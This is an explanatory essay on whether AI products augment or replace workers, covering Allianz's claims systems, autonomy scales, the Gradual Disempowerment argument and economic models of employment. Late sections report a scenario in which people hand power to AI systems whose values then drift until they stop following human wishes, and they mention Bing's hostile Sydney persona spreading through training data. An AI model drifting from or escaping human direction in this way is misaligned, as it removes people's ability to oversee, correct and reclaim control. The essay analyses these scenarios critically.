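# Building AI to Assist People or to Replace Them: How Far Product Design Affects Human Disempowerment

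## What does it mean for an AI product to assist people or replace them?

AI products differ in how much of a task they leave to a person. In augmentation, a person still does or directs the task, and the AI makes that person more capable. In replacement, also known as full automation, the AI does the whole task or job that a person did before. Economists study the difference mainly for its effect on wages and jobs. Some AI researchers think more is at stake. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes how people could slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and states as AI takes over the roles these systems have needed people to fill. People disagree about how much control the companies that build AI products have over whether those products assist people or replace them.

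### One insurer, three arrangements

The German insurer Allianz uses AI on claims in ways that cover most of the range from assisting people to replacing them. In 2024, it launched its Insurance Copilot for car claims in Austria. The software summarizes the claim and the contract, checks invoices against the account of the accident, flags discrepancies, suggests a next step and drafts emails. A claims handler verifies all this and decides whether the policy covers the damage and what to pay. This is a clear case of augmentation, because the handler does the same job as before with less searching.

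When storms cut the power in Australia, customers file many insurance claims for spoiled food. Since July 2025, a system called Project Nemo has processed those under 500 Australian dollars. According to Allianz's *How Agentic AI Is Transforming Insurance Claims Processing*, it uses seven AI agents. One plans the work, one handles data security, and four others confirm that the policy covers spoilage, check for a matching storm, check for fraud and set the payout. The last writes a summary for an employee, who makes the payment decision. The process takes less than five minutes from the customer's filing to the employee's review.

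In German pet insurance, software often decides claims without an employee. It reads the invoice that a customer uploads, checks fields such as the date and the policy number, compares them with the policy and pays within hours. Uncertain cases go to a person. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that 49.7% of claims went through fully automatically in 2025, so the software has replaced the claims handler for about half of these claims. Staff check samples, and Allianz promises that a person takes over whenever a customer complains.

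Each of these is a form of delegation, in which a person or organization hands a task or decision to an AI system. The degree of delegation is how much then happens without human input. Nemo also relies on AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task over many steps, using tools and choosing their own next actions. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no widely accepted definition of the term, even among the leading companies. OpenAI describes agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which comes close to describing replacement. Anthropic's definition depends on whether the model directs its own process and tool use, which leaves more room for a person to step in.

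"Human in the loop" is also used inconsistently. Strictly, it means that a person must review, approve or make a decision before it takes effect. Allianz uses the phrase more loosely, for designated people who monitor a system and can intervene. On the same page where it describes automatic pet payouts with sample checks, it also says that employees "remain the final decisionmakers". Under the strict definition, Nemo has a human in the loop but the automatic pet payouts do not, because most of that money is paid without anyone at the company checking.

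Allianz used these arrangements for different kinds of claims, so we can't conclude that it could have picked any arrangement for any claim. A car accident can be complicated and expensive, a spoiled fridge is cheap, and a routine vet's invoice mostly requires reading. To see what design alone contributes, we have to compare different designs for the same task.

### A scale of autonomy

In a thought experiment, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes five agents that a developer could build with the same model, tools and computer to handle the same request, which is to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since the release of ChatGPT. The agents differ in autonomy, which the paper defines as the extent to which the developer designs an agent to operate without the user's involvement. Such scales are much older than language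 models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for remote-controlled undersea work, and the car industry has its own levels for automated driving. Feng and colleagues name each level after the role that remains for the user.

| Level and role of the user | Who starts and plans the work | What the user sees on the way | How the user can stop or change it |
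|---|---|---|---|
| 1, operator | The user plans, and calls on the agent for each piece | Everything, since the user runs the workflow | By not calling on the agent, or by turning down its suggestions |
| 2, collaborator | The user makes a request; both plan | All the agent's work, for instance in a shared document | By editing the work or taking it over at any point |
| 3, consultant | The user makes a request; the agent plans and asks for comments | A running draft, with questions from the agent | By pausing the agent and asking for changes, often with no way to take over directly |
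| 4, approver | The user makes a request; the agent plans | The plan, for information only, and requests for approval | By refusing an approval |
| 5, observer | The user makes a request; the agent plans and decides everything | Activity logs | By an emergency off-switch and nothing else |

The steps between levels can look small in practice. In the thought experiment, a level 3 agent might ask what format the user wants for the final report. A level 4 agent has already chosen a casual document with bullet points and asks the user to confirm. The user has a say in both cases, but at level 4 they are reacting to a choice the agent has made, and someone in a hurry will probably click yes.

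Insurance Copilot sits near level 1 on this scale and Nemo at about level 4. The automatic pet payouts are close to level 5, but the system as a whole is a little below it because it sends uncertain cases to staff. Feng and colleagues think level 1 suits high-stakes work that requires expertise and level 4 suits large numbers of low-stakes decisions, which is roughly how Allianz sorted its claims.

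The scale does not show a change in who starts the task. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, so a user starts the task at every level, though that user may be another AI agent. At Nemo, the planning agent begins when a customer files a claim, without an employee starting anything. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which documents 30 widely used products as of the end of 2025, found that the same happens with many agents that businesses set up for themselves. A new email or a change in a database can start such an agent, with no person involved while it works.

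In the index, chat assistants mostly operated at levels 1 to 3, and agents that control a web browser at levels 4 and 5. Tools for building business agents involved the customer closely during setup and ran at levels 3 to 5 once in use. A single product could span most of the scale, with ordinary chat at level 1 and a "deep research" mode in the same window at level 3 or higher. So it makes little sense to label a company, or even a product, as simply for or against replacement.

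The products differed in how well they let users see and stop an agent's work. Ten of the 30 showed detailed traces of the agent's actions. Twenty had a documented way to pause or stop the agent. Staufer and colleagues found none for four others, even though those agents act on their own. Feng and colleagues treat an off-switch as the minimum at level 5. Staufer and colleagues relied on public documents, not tests, so some of those products may have an undocumented stop button.

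Feng and colleagues conclude from their five agents that autonomy is "a deliberate design decision", separate from capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult the user before each action, while a weak one has high autonomy if it runs a narrow job, such as bulk calculations, unsupervised in the background. This seems right about what developers can build, but it leaves open whether all five versions would work equally well or find buyers.

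Their proposal for measuring autonomy also shows how hard it is to separate design choices from capability. An evaluator would run the agent alone, then gradually add human involvement until the agent reaches a set success rate. The amount of help it needed would determine its autonomy level. An agent could be rated level 3 because its developer built it to ask questions, or because it wasn't good enough to finish without help. If the second reason is more common, products will move up the scale as models improve, without anyone deciding that they should.

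### Partnership as a stage

The hope for partnership is nearly as old as the idea of working with a computer in real time. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) wanted people and computers to think together. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, and computers would do the routine work in between. This division of labor is close to the one in Insurance Copilot. Licklider had tried to track his own working hours in 1957 and found that he spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, by looking things up, plotting graphs and converting other people's measurements into comparable form. He was the only subject, and he admitted that the sample was inadequate.

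Licklider also contrasted partnership with some large computer systems of the 1950s, whose designers had aimed at full automation and fallen short. Human operators did whatever had proved infeasible to automate, and he suggested that such systems might be called "humanly extended machines." The employee at the end of Nemo's chain of agents looks a little like one of those operators. The difference, if Allianz keeps its word, is that the company put the employee there on purpose: "By design, payout decisions are never automated."

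Artificial intelligence, the rival aim of building machines that do the thinking themselves, already had supporters, and Licklider did not try to refute them. He conceded that machines might eventually outdo the brain in most of its functions. He claimed only that there would first be a fairly long interim in which people and computers working together would make the main intellectual advances. He therefore expected augmentation to end. Based on an Air Force study group's estimate, he allowed fifteen years for the interim, but added that it might last ten or 500. The rival aim now has corporate backing. OpenAI's central goal is artificial general intelligence, which it defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) quotes this definition as a sign of where the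 industry is heading.

### Who decides what

Developers make some of the decisions that determine where a product falls on the scale from assisting people to replacing them, beginning with what the model learns to do. Unger and Narayanan (2026) point out in *Steering AI Beyond Automation* that training data for most professions consists of finished work without the steps that led to it. A model trained on a thousand Renaissance paintings, but no sketches or revisions, may produce another painting, but it cannot guide a painter through making one. Software is the exception, because public code repositories record the process as well as the result. Developers can choose to collect such records for law or medicine, though doing so is expensive. The records could be used either to assist professionals or to replace them, since companies that want to automate those professions are seeking the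 same data.

The developer also chooses what to sell and whether to charge by the number of people who use the tool or by the number of claims it settles. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine three AI tools for an airline that wants reliable, cheap aircraft maintenance. One uses cameras and sensors on a hard hat to guide an untrained worker through each repair. Another reads a trained technician's photographs and notes, asks questions and recommends tests. A person does the repair with either tool, but only the second draws on a technician's knowledge. The fact that a person is still involved in a task is therefore weak evidence that the tool augments workers.

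Designers also choose a product's autonomy default, which sets the actions an agent may take without asking, and what a reviewer gets to see. Unger and Narayanan distinguish "black box" agents, which deliver only an output, from "white box" agents, which also show their sources, assumptions, methods and uncertainties. They imagine a world without open-source software, in which coding agents learned to write only finished programs in machine-readable form. Engineers could accept or reject these programs but could hardly read or work on them. Unger and Narayanan expect that such agents would replace engineers, whereas today's amplify them. This is conjecture, but it shows why approval means less when the reviewer sees only the result.

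The buyer also decides much of whether a product assists people or replaces them. Allianz's technology arm built *Insurance Copilot* on large language models, and Allianz reserved the payout decision for its staff. Other large firms have formal rules for this. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) describes one company's system, in which reviewers rate what an agent can do and then separately decide how much it may do. The rating informs the second decision but does not determine it. Staufer and colleagues call a business agent a joint product of the platform and the business customer, and say that neither fully controls or can see what the other contributed. In HubSpot's agent builder, for example, actions require approval unless the customer changes the setting, and agents that start automatically can run without approval.

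Users decide which tasks to hand over to an AI and whether to read its work before approving it, sometimes without realizing they are making a choice. Lassiter and Bent cite a study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent, and hesitated to give it instructions because they could not tell how far it would go. The state decides which tasks require a qualified person. In the United States, uncertified aircraft technicians must work under a certified mechanic until they have enough experience to sit the federal exams. While that rule stands, an airline cannot give repairs to untrained workers wearing smart hard hats without a qualified person in charge, whatever the developer intended.

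Unger and Narayanan, like Acemoglu and colleagues, think AI can develop in more than one direction, so design decisions of this kind affect how much power people keep. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) call the choice between tools that assist people and agents that fully automate their work "a false choice". They argue that agents that replace people will be so much more useful that someone will inevitably build them.

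## How could replacing people at work lead to human disempowerment?

If companies are going to automate most work whatever anyone prefers, people could lose more than their wages. *Gradual Disempowerment*, which Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four co-authors published in January 2025, argues that people could also lose their influence over society without anyone setting out to take it. This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

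### Why institutions need people

Markets, governments and cultures mostly produce things that people want, though unevenly and with terrible exceptions. *Gradual Disempowerment* gives two reasons. People steer these systems on purpose, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. The systems also run on human labor and thought, so whoever is in charge has to keep people fed, educated and reasonably cooperative. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence protects people more than their deliberate steering does. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

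The paper uses the example of a cup of coffee, which a customer in a rich city can reliably buy because farmers, truckers and baristas, mostly out of self-interest, keep a long supply chain going. The customer has money to spend mainly because they do useful work too. The paper puts US consumer spending at about 70% of GDP and payments for labor at about 60%. So people do most of the work, and their earnings let them decide much of what the economy makes. If AI does the work instead, most people lose the wages that gave them this influence.

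Earlier machines didn't have this effect. A calculator took over arithmetic, but somebody still had to know which sum to do. AI could take over both the sum and the judgment, which would leave displaced workers without a more complex job to move into. The argument depends on this premise about future capabilities. If people stay better than AI at many kinds of valuable work, employers will still need them.

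Governments need citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. The paper cites the historical sociologist Charles Tilly for the view that this need pushed states to become more inclusive. They built schools because they needed educated workers, and extended political rights partly because they needed motivated soldiers. Police and soldiers can also refuse orders, which limits even dictators. The closest test case is states funded by oil revenue, whose governments depend less on taxpayers and tend to respond to them less. AI profits could have the same effect.

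Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, base their argument on this comparison between AI and oil wealth. Once AI can do the work, they argue, powerful people and organizations will have no incentive to invest in everyone else. The comparison is good, but oil is a milder case because an oil state still needs people to staff its ministries and security forces. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. Strong institutions can evidently protect people when the government has another source of money, at least while people still staff those institutions.

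The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so a belief that ruins the people who hold it tends to die out with them. Once AI systems write and select much of what people read, an idea could spread simply because machines reproduce it easily. The paper's early example, which did little harm, is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts ended up in training data, and models from other companies could take on the same character after a few lines of prompting.

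### How the losses reinforce one another

If one system fails people, another might make up for it. If AI destroys wages, for instance, governments could tax AI and pay everyone an income. *Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that this could keep people comfortable, but argues that it moves the problem elsewhere, because citizens would depend for their income on a government that no longer depended on their taxes. David Duvenaud, a co-author, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that many citizens might become more or less full-time activists, because the only way left to get ahead would be to persuade the government to give their group more.

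Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend those profits on making further replacement easier. Tobacco companies similarly spent decades trying to influence legislation and public attitudes. Letting the government police AI-made culture might help, but it would give officials more control over what voters hear. These links are all plausible, though the paper doesn't estimate their strength. But governments have broken up monopolies and outlawed profitable practices, and the paper says less about when such checks succeed.

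Disempowerment could be mild or severe. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than they are today but control a shrinking share of resources and decisions. They live well on dividends or state payments, while most economic activity serves ends they did not choose and may not understand. In the same interview with Rob Wiblin, Duvenaud compares them to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections, yet an enormous new source of wealth grew up mostly without them.

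In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich. AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and companies stop maintaining supply chains for customers who have little money. People might get entertainment almost for free but still have trouble affording food. The paper describes how absolute disempowerment could happen, but it doesn't show that relative disempowerment would usually lead to it.

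According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), disempowerment becomes permanent only if people have lost every realistic means of getting their influence back, so more automation is not enough by itself. Allianz could probably return its automated pet insurance claims to staff within months, but a country that had stopped training doctors twenty years earlier would find it much harder to return medicine to people.

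### What pushes companies to replace people

The paper names four incentives for companies to adopt AI, and competition is the most familiar. A company that has a person check every AI decision works more slowly and pays more than a rival that doesn't. If the AI's decisions are good enough, customers and investors will favor the rival. Another incentive is scale, because a person needs years to become an expert, while a company can copy a working AI system for the price of the computing power. This gives investors a reason to put their money into businesses that rely on AI.

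Gaps in regulation also encourage employers to replace people. An employer must provide a worker with a minimum wage, safe conditions and social security contributions, but has no comparable obligations for software. Kulveit and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that AI systems operated in a "regulatory vacuum". This was too strong even then, since the European Union had already passed its AI law, but their point about the cost of employing people still holds.

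The remaining, less obvious incentive is anticipatory disinvestment. When companies expect AI to take over a job, they have less reason to train people for it, and students have less reason to choose it. Some years later, skilled workers are scarce and automation looks necessary. Expectation alone can start this cycle, so developers may have more influence here than the paper suggests. A company that announces that AI will automate a profession could reduce the number of new entrants before its product can do the work.

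### What the labor share shows so far

According to the paper, labor's share of US GDP has stayed at around 60% for over a century. If AI were already making the economy less dependent on people, this share should fall. It can look as if it already has, because another common measure, employees' pay and benefits, is only about half of US gross domestic income.

But much of the gap between the two figures comes from how they are defined. The 60% includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their own labor, while the lower figure covers only employees. A real fall in either measure would fit the argument, but it could also result from weaker bargaining by workers or unusually high profits for reasons unrelated to AI. Both figures are also very far from the paper's scenario, in which labor's share gradually falls toward zero.

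Wages could be a poor warning sign. In a simplified model in *Gradual Disempowerment*, AI takes over a growing fraction of tasks until none are left for people. Wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. If the real economy behaved like this, we could learn little from healthy wages about how close the collapse was. *Gradual Disempowerment* also suggests tracking measures such as the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems and the amount of money these systems spend without supervision.

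### What is left for developers to decide

None of the four incentives is a decision by an AI developer. The paper says the harm could come simply from people and institutions "following their local incentives", and it mentions AI companies mainly as businesses with a financial reason to oppose some regulation. It lists ways to limit AI's influence, including mandatory human oversight, restrictions on autonomy and taxes on AI revenue, but says they would serve "mostly as stopgaps". Each limit means giving up something valuable, and the more valuable it is, the more a company or country gains by evading the limit. A developer that limits its product's autonomy would presumably face the same problem, because buyers who want more autonomy can go to a competitor.

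The paper also gives developers no clear target, because it leaves open the research question of how to distinguish AI that usefully augments people from AI that displaces their influence. More than a year later, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) repeats the question as a priority and warns that people might not notice a subtle loss of control until they had already given up authority.

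Whether a person still carries out a task is not a reliable guide to whether people have lost influence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of real conversations with AI assistants, found assistants writing complete scripts for personal decisions that involved the users' values. Users sent the messages themselves, apparently word for word, so this looks like augmentation, but the AI had done much of the deciding. By contrast, Allianz's software has replaced people in reading routine vet invoices, and it is hard to see what influence over society anyone lost. The claims handlers did lose some of their work, though, and the paper's argument is about many such losses added together.

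About a year after the paper, one of its co-authors looked back on it in *ten different ways of thinking about gradual disempowerment*, which puts more weight on what developers are trying to do. The list begins with the "more-or-less explicit goal" of many AI companies and researchers to automate all human labor. A company can change its goal by itself, which it cannot do with competitive pressure. But the post also returns to competition, comparing AI to an untrustworthy subordinate so skilled that an organization feels compelled to rely on them anyway. If buyers will behave this way, a developer with more modest goals may lose business.

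Drago and Laine (2025) argue more directly, in *The Use of Knowledge in (AGI) Society*, that AI labs risk causing the intelligence curse by aiming for systems that could make all human labor obsolete. They want developers to build tools that make people's work more valuable instead. They too expect such tools to keep people competitive only for a time, but they think the extra years could matter a great deal, because more people could acquire skills, property and political protection while employers and governments still need them. Kulveit and colleagues partly agree, since they allow that stopgaps may be important steps toward a more robust solution.

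This view has some support among other experts, though it is hard to tell how much from a single anonymous comment. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one participant changed their rating of the developers of general-purpose AI from "highly" to "primarily" responsible for the risk to human autonomy, reasoning that developers define the design, objectives and constraints that determine how much autonomy people keep.

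The disagreement affects which problems AI companies take responsibility for. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm, excludes structural risks. These are harms from interactions among many people, organizations or AI systems, which changing one person's behavior or one system's alignment or safety controls would not have prevented. Gradual disempowerment seems to fit this definition. But a product decision at a large developer can change the behavior of many people at once. *Who's in Charge?* cites a figure of over 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT alone. If such decisions affect how much influence people keep, DeepMind's reason for the exclusion is weaker, though less so if competitors would quickly supply whatever one developer withheld. Other companies' safety work has a similar gap. *Dimensional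 Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) observes that capability assessments at leading labs typically deal with sudden loss of control.

### Would people put up with it?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment leave out most of what societies do when a technology hurts them. In these scenarios, every feedback loop makes matters worse, people hardly organize or fight back, and nothing they do slows the process. Jedlička considers this a form of technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own course and society adjusts to it.

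Workers may resist being replaced, as they have before. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and rioters destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. During its 2023 strike, the Writers Guild of America demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička points out that many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled and may be better able to organize than earlier workers. The course of automation is also likely to differ between countries. The European Union's labor protections and welfare systems might reduce the harm to workers, while the Chinese Communist Party could control deployment more tightly. Jedlička also describes a possible "social singularity", in which the expectation of very powerful AI sets off a political upheaval large enough to redirect the technology before it arrives.

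The criticism is a little unfair to *Gradual Disempowerment*, which does discuss whether people would notice and coordinate. It argues that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, and that governments with advanced AI could stop unrest before it became a threat. But companies and governments would be most able to do this late in the process. The paper pays too little attention to the possibility that people could resist much earlier, while employers and governments still needed them.

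Timing is also a problem for Jedlička. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and replacement removes that need. If people wait until job losses are severe, they may have little work left to withhold. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and that a failed uprising could strengthen the existing order. Success in one country would not be enough either. Kulveit and colleagues worry that countries that gave up some of AI's economic benefits to protect their citizens' influence would fall behind those that did not.

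Jedlička also allows that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupted them. So the objection doesn't rule out gradual disempowerment, but it is a good reason to doubt that the process would be smooth, global or inevitable. It also suggests that early choices could matter more than competition alone would imply. In 1846, Britain's Gauge Act settled a long dispute over the width of railway tracks, with lasting technical and financial effects. Jedlička expects early decisions about AI's training data, interfaces and governance to have similarly lasting effects. If so, a design could outlast the circumstances that first made it attractive, whether it kept people involved or left them out.

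### Would a voluntary handover be bad?

Matthew Barnett, a co-author of *The future of AI is already written*, accepts much of this story but disputes that it has to be bad. Barnett's best guess about how AI could go wrong is quite close to gradual disempowerment. In this scenario, people retire because their labor is no longer worth much, and they hand real power to AI systems while keeping the official titles. The systems' values then drift until the systems stop following human wishes. Barnett thinks it would be wrong for AI to take power by force, but probably good, or at least neutral, for people to transfer it willingly through law and trade.

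Barnett argues that automation would create enough wealth for everyone to live decently. People could live on dividends, welfare, charity and help from relatives, and some would still have service jobs where customers prefer a human. Barnett agrees that it would be bad if large numbers of people became destitute and died, but thinks this is unlikely. Faster progress would also bring medical breakthroughs that could save billions of lives, so delaying it could also lead to deaths.

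Barnett is right that having a smaller share of power is not automatically harmful. People already leave important decisions to doctors and pilots, usually for good reasons. Even *Gradual Disempowerment* says that a culture made mostly by AI would not obviously be bad in itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that any assessment requires judging which forms of influence matter and whose interests count. Someone who cares only about living standards has little reason to object to relative disempowerment, as long as people do not also lose power in absolute terms.

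The steps in the scenario are "voluntary" in that companies and governments agree to each one, but they agree because refusing would leave them behind their rivals. The overall result doesn't require anyone's agreement, and people born later don't get to agree to any of it. The incomes Barnett describes also depend on someone continuing to respect property rights and pay for welfare, even after people have lost most of their bargaining power. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Duvenaud raised the possibility that the resources supporting one "legacy human" might instead run perhaps millions of virtual beings that seemed more deserving, and that supporting the human could come to look irresponsible.

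Trying a gradual handover might be reasonable if people could take power back when AI systems' values drifted or welfare payments fell. But taking power back would be hard in the scenario Barnett describes, because AI systems already control essentially everything by the time they stop following human wishes.

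## Does a product's design determine whether it replaces workers?

Tools that assist people don't necessarily keep them employed, though developers who build such tools in the hope of keeping people necessary assume that they do. According to AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026), Jack Dorsey announced in February 2026 that the payments company Block would cut its staff from 10,000 to fewer than 6,000 because it needed fewer workers with AI tools. The employees who stayed presumably use those tools, so AI augments their work.

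A product can affect a task, a whole job, and total employment and wages in different ways. AI may read mammograms better than a radiologist, but the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson points out in *The Turing Trap* (2022) that a radiologist's job includes 26 other tasks, such as comforting worried patients. Software that replaces radiologists at reading scans could therefore assist them in their job as a whole. Whether hospitals then employ fewer radiologists depends partly on how many more scans doctors order once reading them is cheaper.

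### Five kinds of technology

Acemoglu and colleagues call a technology "pro-worker" if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They sort technologies into five categories and consider only the last one in this table unambiguously pro-worker.

| Category | What changes | Example | Value of workers' expertise | Labor's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
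| Labor-augmenting | Workers do their existing tasks faster | An electric cable stripper in place of a hand tool | May rise or fall | Little change |
| Capital-augmenting | An existing machine gets better | A lighter, faster cable stripper | May rise or fall | Little change |
| Automating | A machine takes over a task | A robot that installs cable | Falls | Falls |
| Expertise-leveling | Less expert workers can do a task that once required experts | A blood oximeter, which spares a technician the lab test | Rises for newcomers, may fall for experts | May rise or fall |
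| New task-creating | People get work that did not exist before | Fiber-optic networks, which electricians had to learn to install | Rises | Rises |

"Labor-augmenting" is a narrower term than "augmentation". A faster tool lets an electrician get more done, but if the price of electrical work falls far enough, electricians could still earn less. New tasks don't have this problem, because they create demand for expertise that hardly anyone has yet. Acemoglu and colleagues also give new tasks as the main reason two centuries of automation haven't pushed labor's share of income toward zero. In 2018, more than six in ten American workers had specialties that did not exist in 1940.

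The aircraft-maintenance tools from the first section show the difference. The United States had 161,000 aircraft technicians in 2024, with median pay of $79,000. If a smart hard hat could guide anyone through a repair, airlines would have no reason to pay that much for training they no longer needed. Technicians' pay would fall even if airlines hired more of them. The second tool advises trained technicians. It makes their knowledge more useful, but it also lets novices do work that only veterans could do before. A third tool uses simulated repairs to train aircraft technicians to maintain spacecraft, then supports them on the job. Acemoglu and colleagues call this one "unequivocally pro-worker" because almost nobody does the work yet, so no established workers would lose out.

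But the second and third tools have much the same features. Both help with diagnosis and offer simulated practice. They fall into different categories mainly because spaceflight is growing and has few technicians. If a company sold the third tool ten years from now, today's trainees would be the veterans facing competition. Acemoglu and colleagues anticipate this but say it worries them less.

New jobs aren't always well paid. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehousing and delivery. Acemoglu and colleagues consider these closer to an expansion of existing work than to new work, because the skills were common or easy to learn.

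### How a tool that assists people can cost jobs

A simple calculation shows how the same tool could either shrink or expand a workforce. Suppose it multiplies each worker's output by 1 + g. Let labor be the only cost, keep wages fixed, and assume that competition passes all the savings on to customers. The price then falls to 1/(1 + g) of what it was. How much more people buy depends on the elasticity of demand, e, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. If e is constant, sales grow by a factor of (1 + g)^e. Each worker now produces 1 + g times as much, so employment changes by a factor of:

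(1 + g)^e ÷ (1 + g) = (1 + g)^(e − 1)

If a tool makes each of a company's 100 workers 50% more productive, g is 0.5 and the price falls by a third. If e is 0.5, sales rise by about 22% and the company needs only 82 workers. If e is 1, it still needs 100. If e is 2, sales more than double and it needs 150.

Jet engines let each pilot carry passengers much farther per hour, but Brynjolfsson notes that demand for air travel grew so much that airlines employed more pilots than before. Demand for handling insurance claims probably hardly grows at all, since drivers don't have more accidents when claims become cheaper to settle. If e is close to zero, the same 50% gain would leave work for only 67 of 100 claims handlers. So even an assistant like Allianz's Insurance Copilot could eliminate a third of the handlers' jobs, unless the company used the extra time to handle claims more carefully.

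These results also depend on the simplifying assumptions. If the company keeps the savings as profit, the price doesn't fall, sales don't grow, and it needs only 67 workers whatever the elasticity. If labor is only half of its costs, the price falls by a sixth instead of a third. With an elasticity of 2, sales then rise by 44%, but the company still needs only 96 workers, slightly fewer than it started with.

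The same formula applies when AI takes over part of a job completely. If it does a third of the work, each person can produce 1.5 times as much, just as if a tool had made them 50% faster. Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that if AI automates 90% of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job". In the simple model, with AI that costs almost nothing, this is true if the elasticity is at least 1. At 0.5, only about 32 of 100 people would still have work.

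If AI does the whole job, however, no increase in demand will bring the workers back. Design matters most when only one task still requires a person, because that task can keep many people employed, and automating it can eliminate all their jobs.

### When automating one person's task helps another

In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson argues that AI researchers have spent too much effort on imitating people. The title refers to Alan Turing's 1950 test, which a machine passes if its answers are indistinguishable from a person's. The better machines imitate people, the more easily they can replace workers, who then lose economic and political bargaining power. The trap is that people without power have no way to improve their position. By contrast, AI that lets people do things they could not do before keeps them indispensable, so they can insist on a share of what it produces.

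Brynjolfsson also thinks augmentation creates more value. If an inventor in ancient Greece had automated all the work of the time, from herding sheep to making pots, people would have had plenty of leisure but nothing like modern health or living standards. We are richer than the ancient Greeks mostly because we have new goods and services. This is a good argument against only automating what people already do, but it doesn't show that people must do the new work, since AI could both invent new products and make them.

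Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb argue in a direct reply, *The Turing Transformation* (2023), that "one person's automation can be another's augmentation". They model a job with two tasks, one that requires a rare skill and one that anyone can do. Without AI, companies hire only skilled people, who each spend an hour on each task and produce one unit of output. If AI does the skilled task, companies can hire anyone, and each worker can spend both hours on the other task.

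Suppose that dividing the job between worker and AI wastes 40% of the output, reducing it from 2 units per worker to 1.2, and that the AI costs a fifth of what remains. That leaves 0.96 units per worker. If companies compete for workers, everyone earns about that much. A skilled worker who used to earn 1 unit loses a little, while someone who could have earned only 0.8 elsewhere gains. Agrawal and colleagues call this a Turing Transformation. It requires cheap AI and many people who lacked the rare skill but can do the rest of the job. In the version of the model that they adapted from Acemoglu, every worker already has the skill, so wages can fall and nobody gains access to a better job.

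Taxis are Agrawal and colleagues' clearest example. London's taxi drivers study the streets for three or four years before they qualify, and phone maps now give everyone that knowledge for free. Agrawal's group accepts that taxi drivers' wages fell. But the United States had about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018, and by 2023 more than ten times as many people drove for Uber alone. Acemoglu and colleagues also describe more drivers and lower relative pay, but refuse to call the change pro-worker. The two groups mostly agree about what happened but disagree about how to weigh the losses of established drivers against the opportunities of new ones.

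Personal computers and the internet count as augmentation because they did things that people could not do, but Agrawal and colleagues argue that they mainly helped educated, well-paid workers and reduced opportunities for people in the middle. By contrast, an AI system that suggested replies to call-center staff copied what their best colleagues already did, and it helped the newest and least productive workers most.

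This is a strong objection to judging a product by whether it imitates people. But a Turing Transformation lasts only while people are needed for the second task. Navigation software opened taxi driving to millions of people, and driverless taxis could take that work from both the new drivers and the old ones.

### Can anyone predict the effect from the design?

In 2026 Joshua Gans, one of the three economists who wrote the reply, criticized the idea of "pro-worker AI" itself. Gans argued that Acemoglu and colleagues want technology both to spread expertise and to make it more valuable. Expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, so a tool that gives it to more people tends to lower its price. Universal education did this to literacy, ending the large advantage readers had when few people could read. Few people would call universal education bad for workers, though its effects would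 be mixed under the five categories.

The comparison is a little unfair, because Acemoglu and colleagues say explicitly that a technology can be desirable without being pro-worker. A technology can also increase demand for a skill faster than it increases the number of people who have it, so their definition isn't strictly contradictory. But Gans is right that it is hard to tell in advance which effect will be larger. Acemoglu and colleagues give an AI teaching aid as an example of a pro-worker product, and say that schools "might ultimately want to hire more teachers". Schools might also find that less qualified people could now teach well enough, and a developer can't determine which happens by changing the software.

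The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, adds historical examples in *The Mirage of "Pro-Worker AI" via Public Policy* (2026). Cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and gave tellers other work, and spreadsheets led to new careers in financial analysis. These examples show that automation can create jobs, but they are all cases that turned out well. In Britain, cheaper yarn from spinning machines at first increased demand for handloom weavers, but their earnings fell by two-thirds in the early decades of the 19th century as factories took over weaving too.

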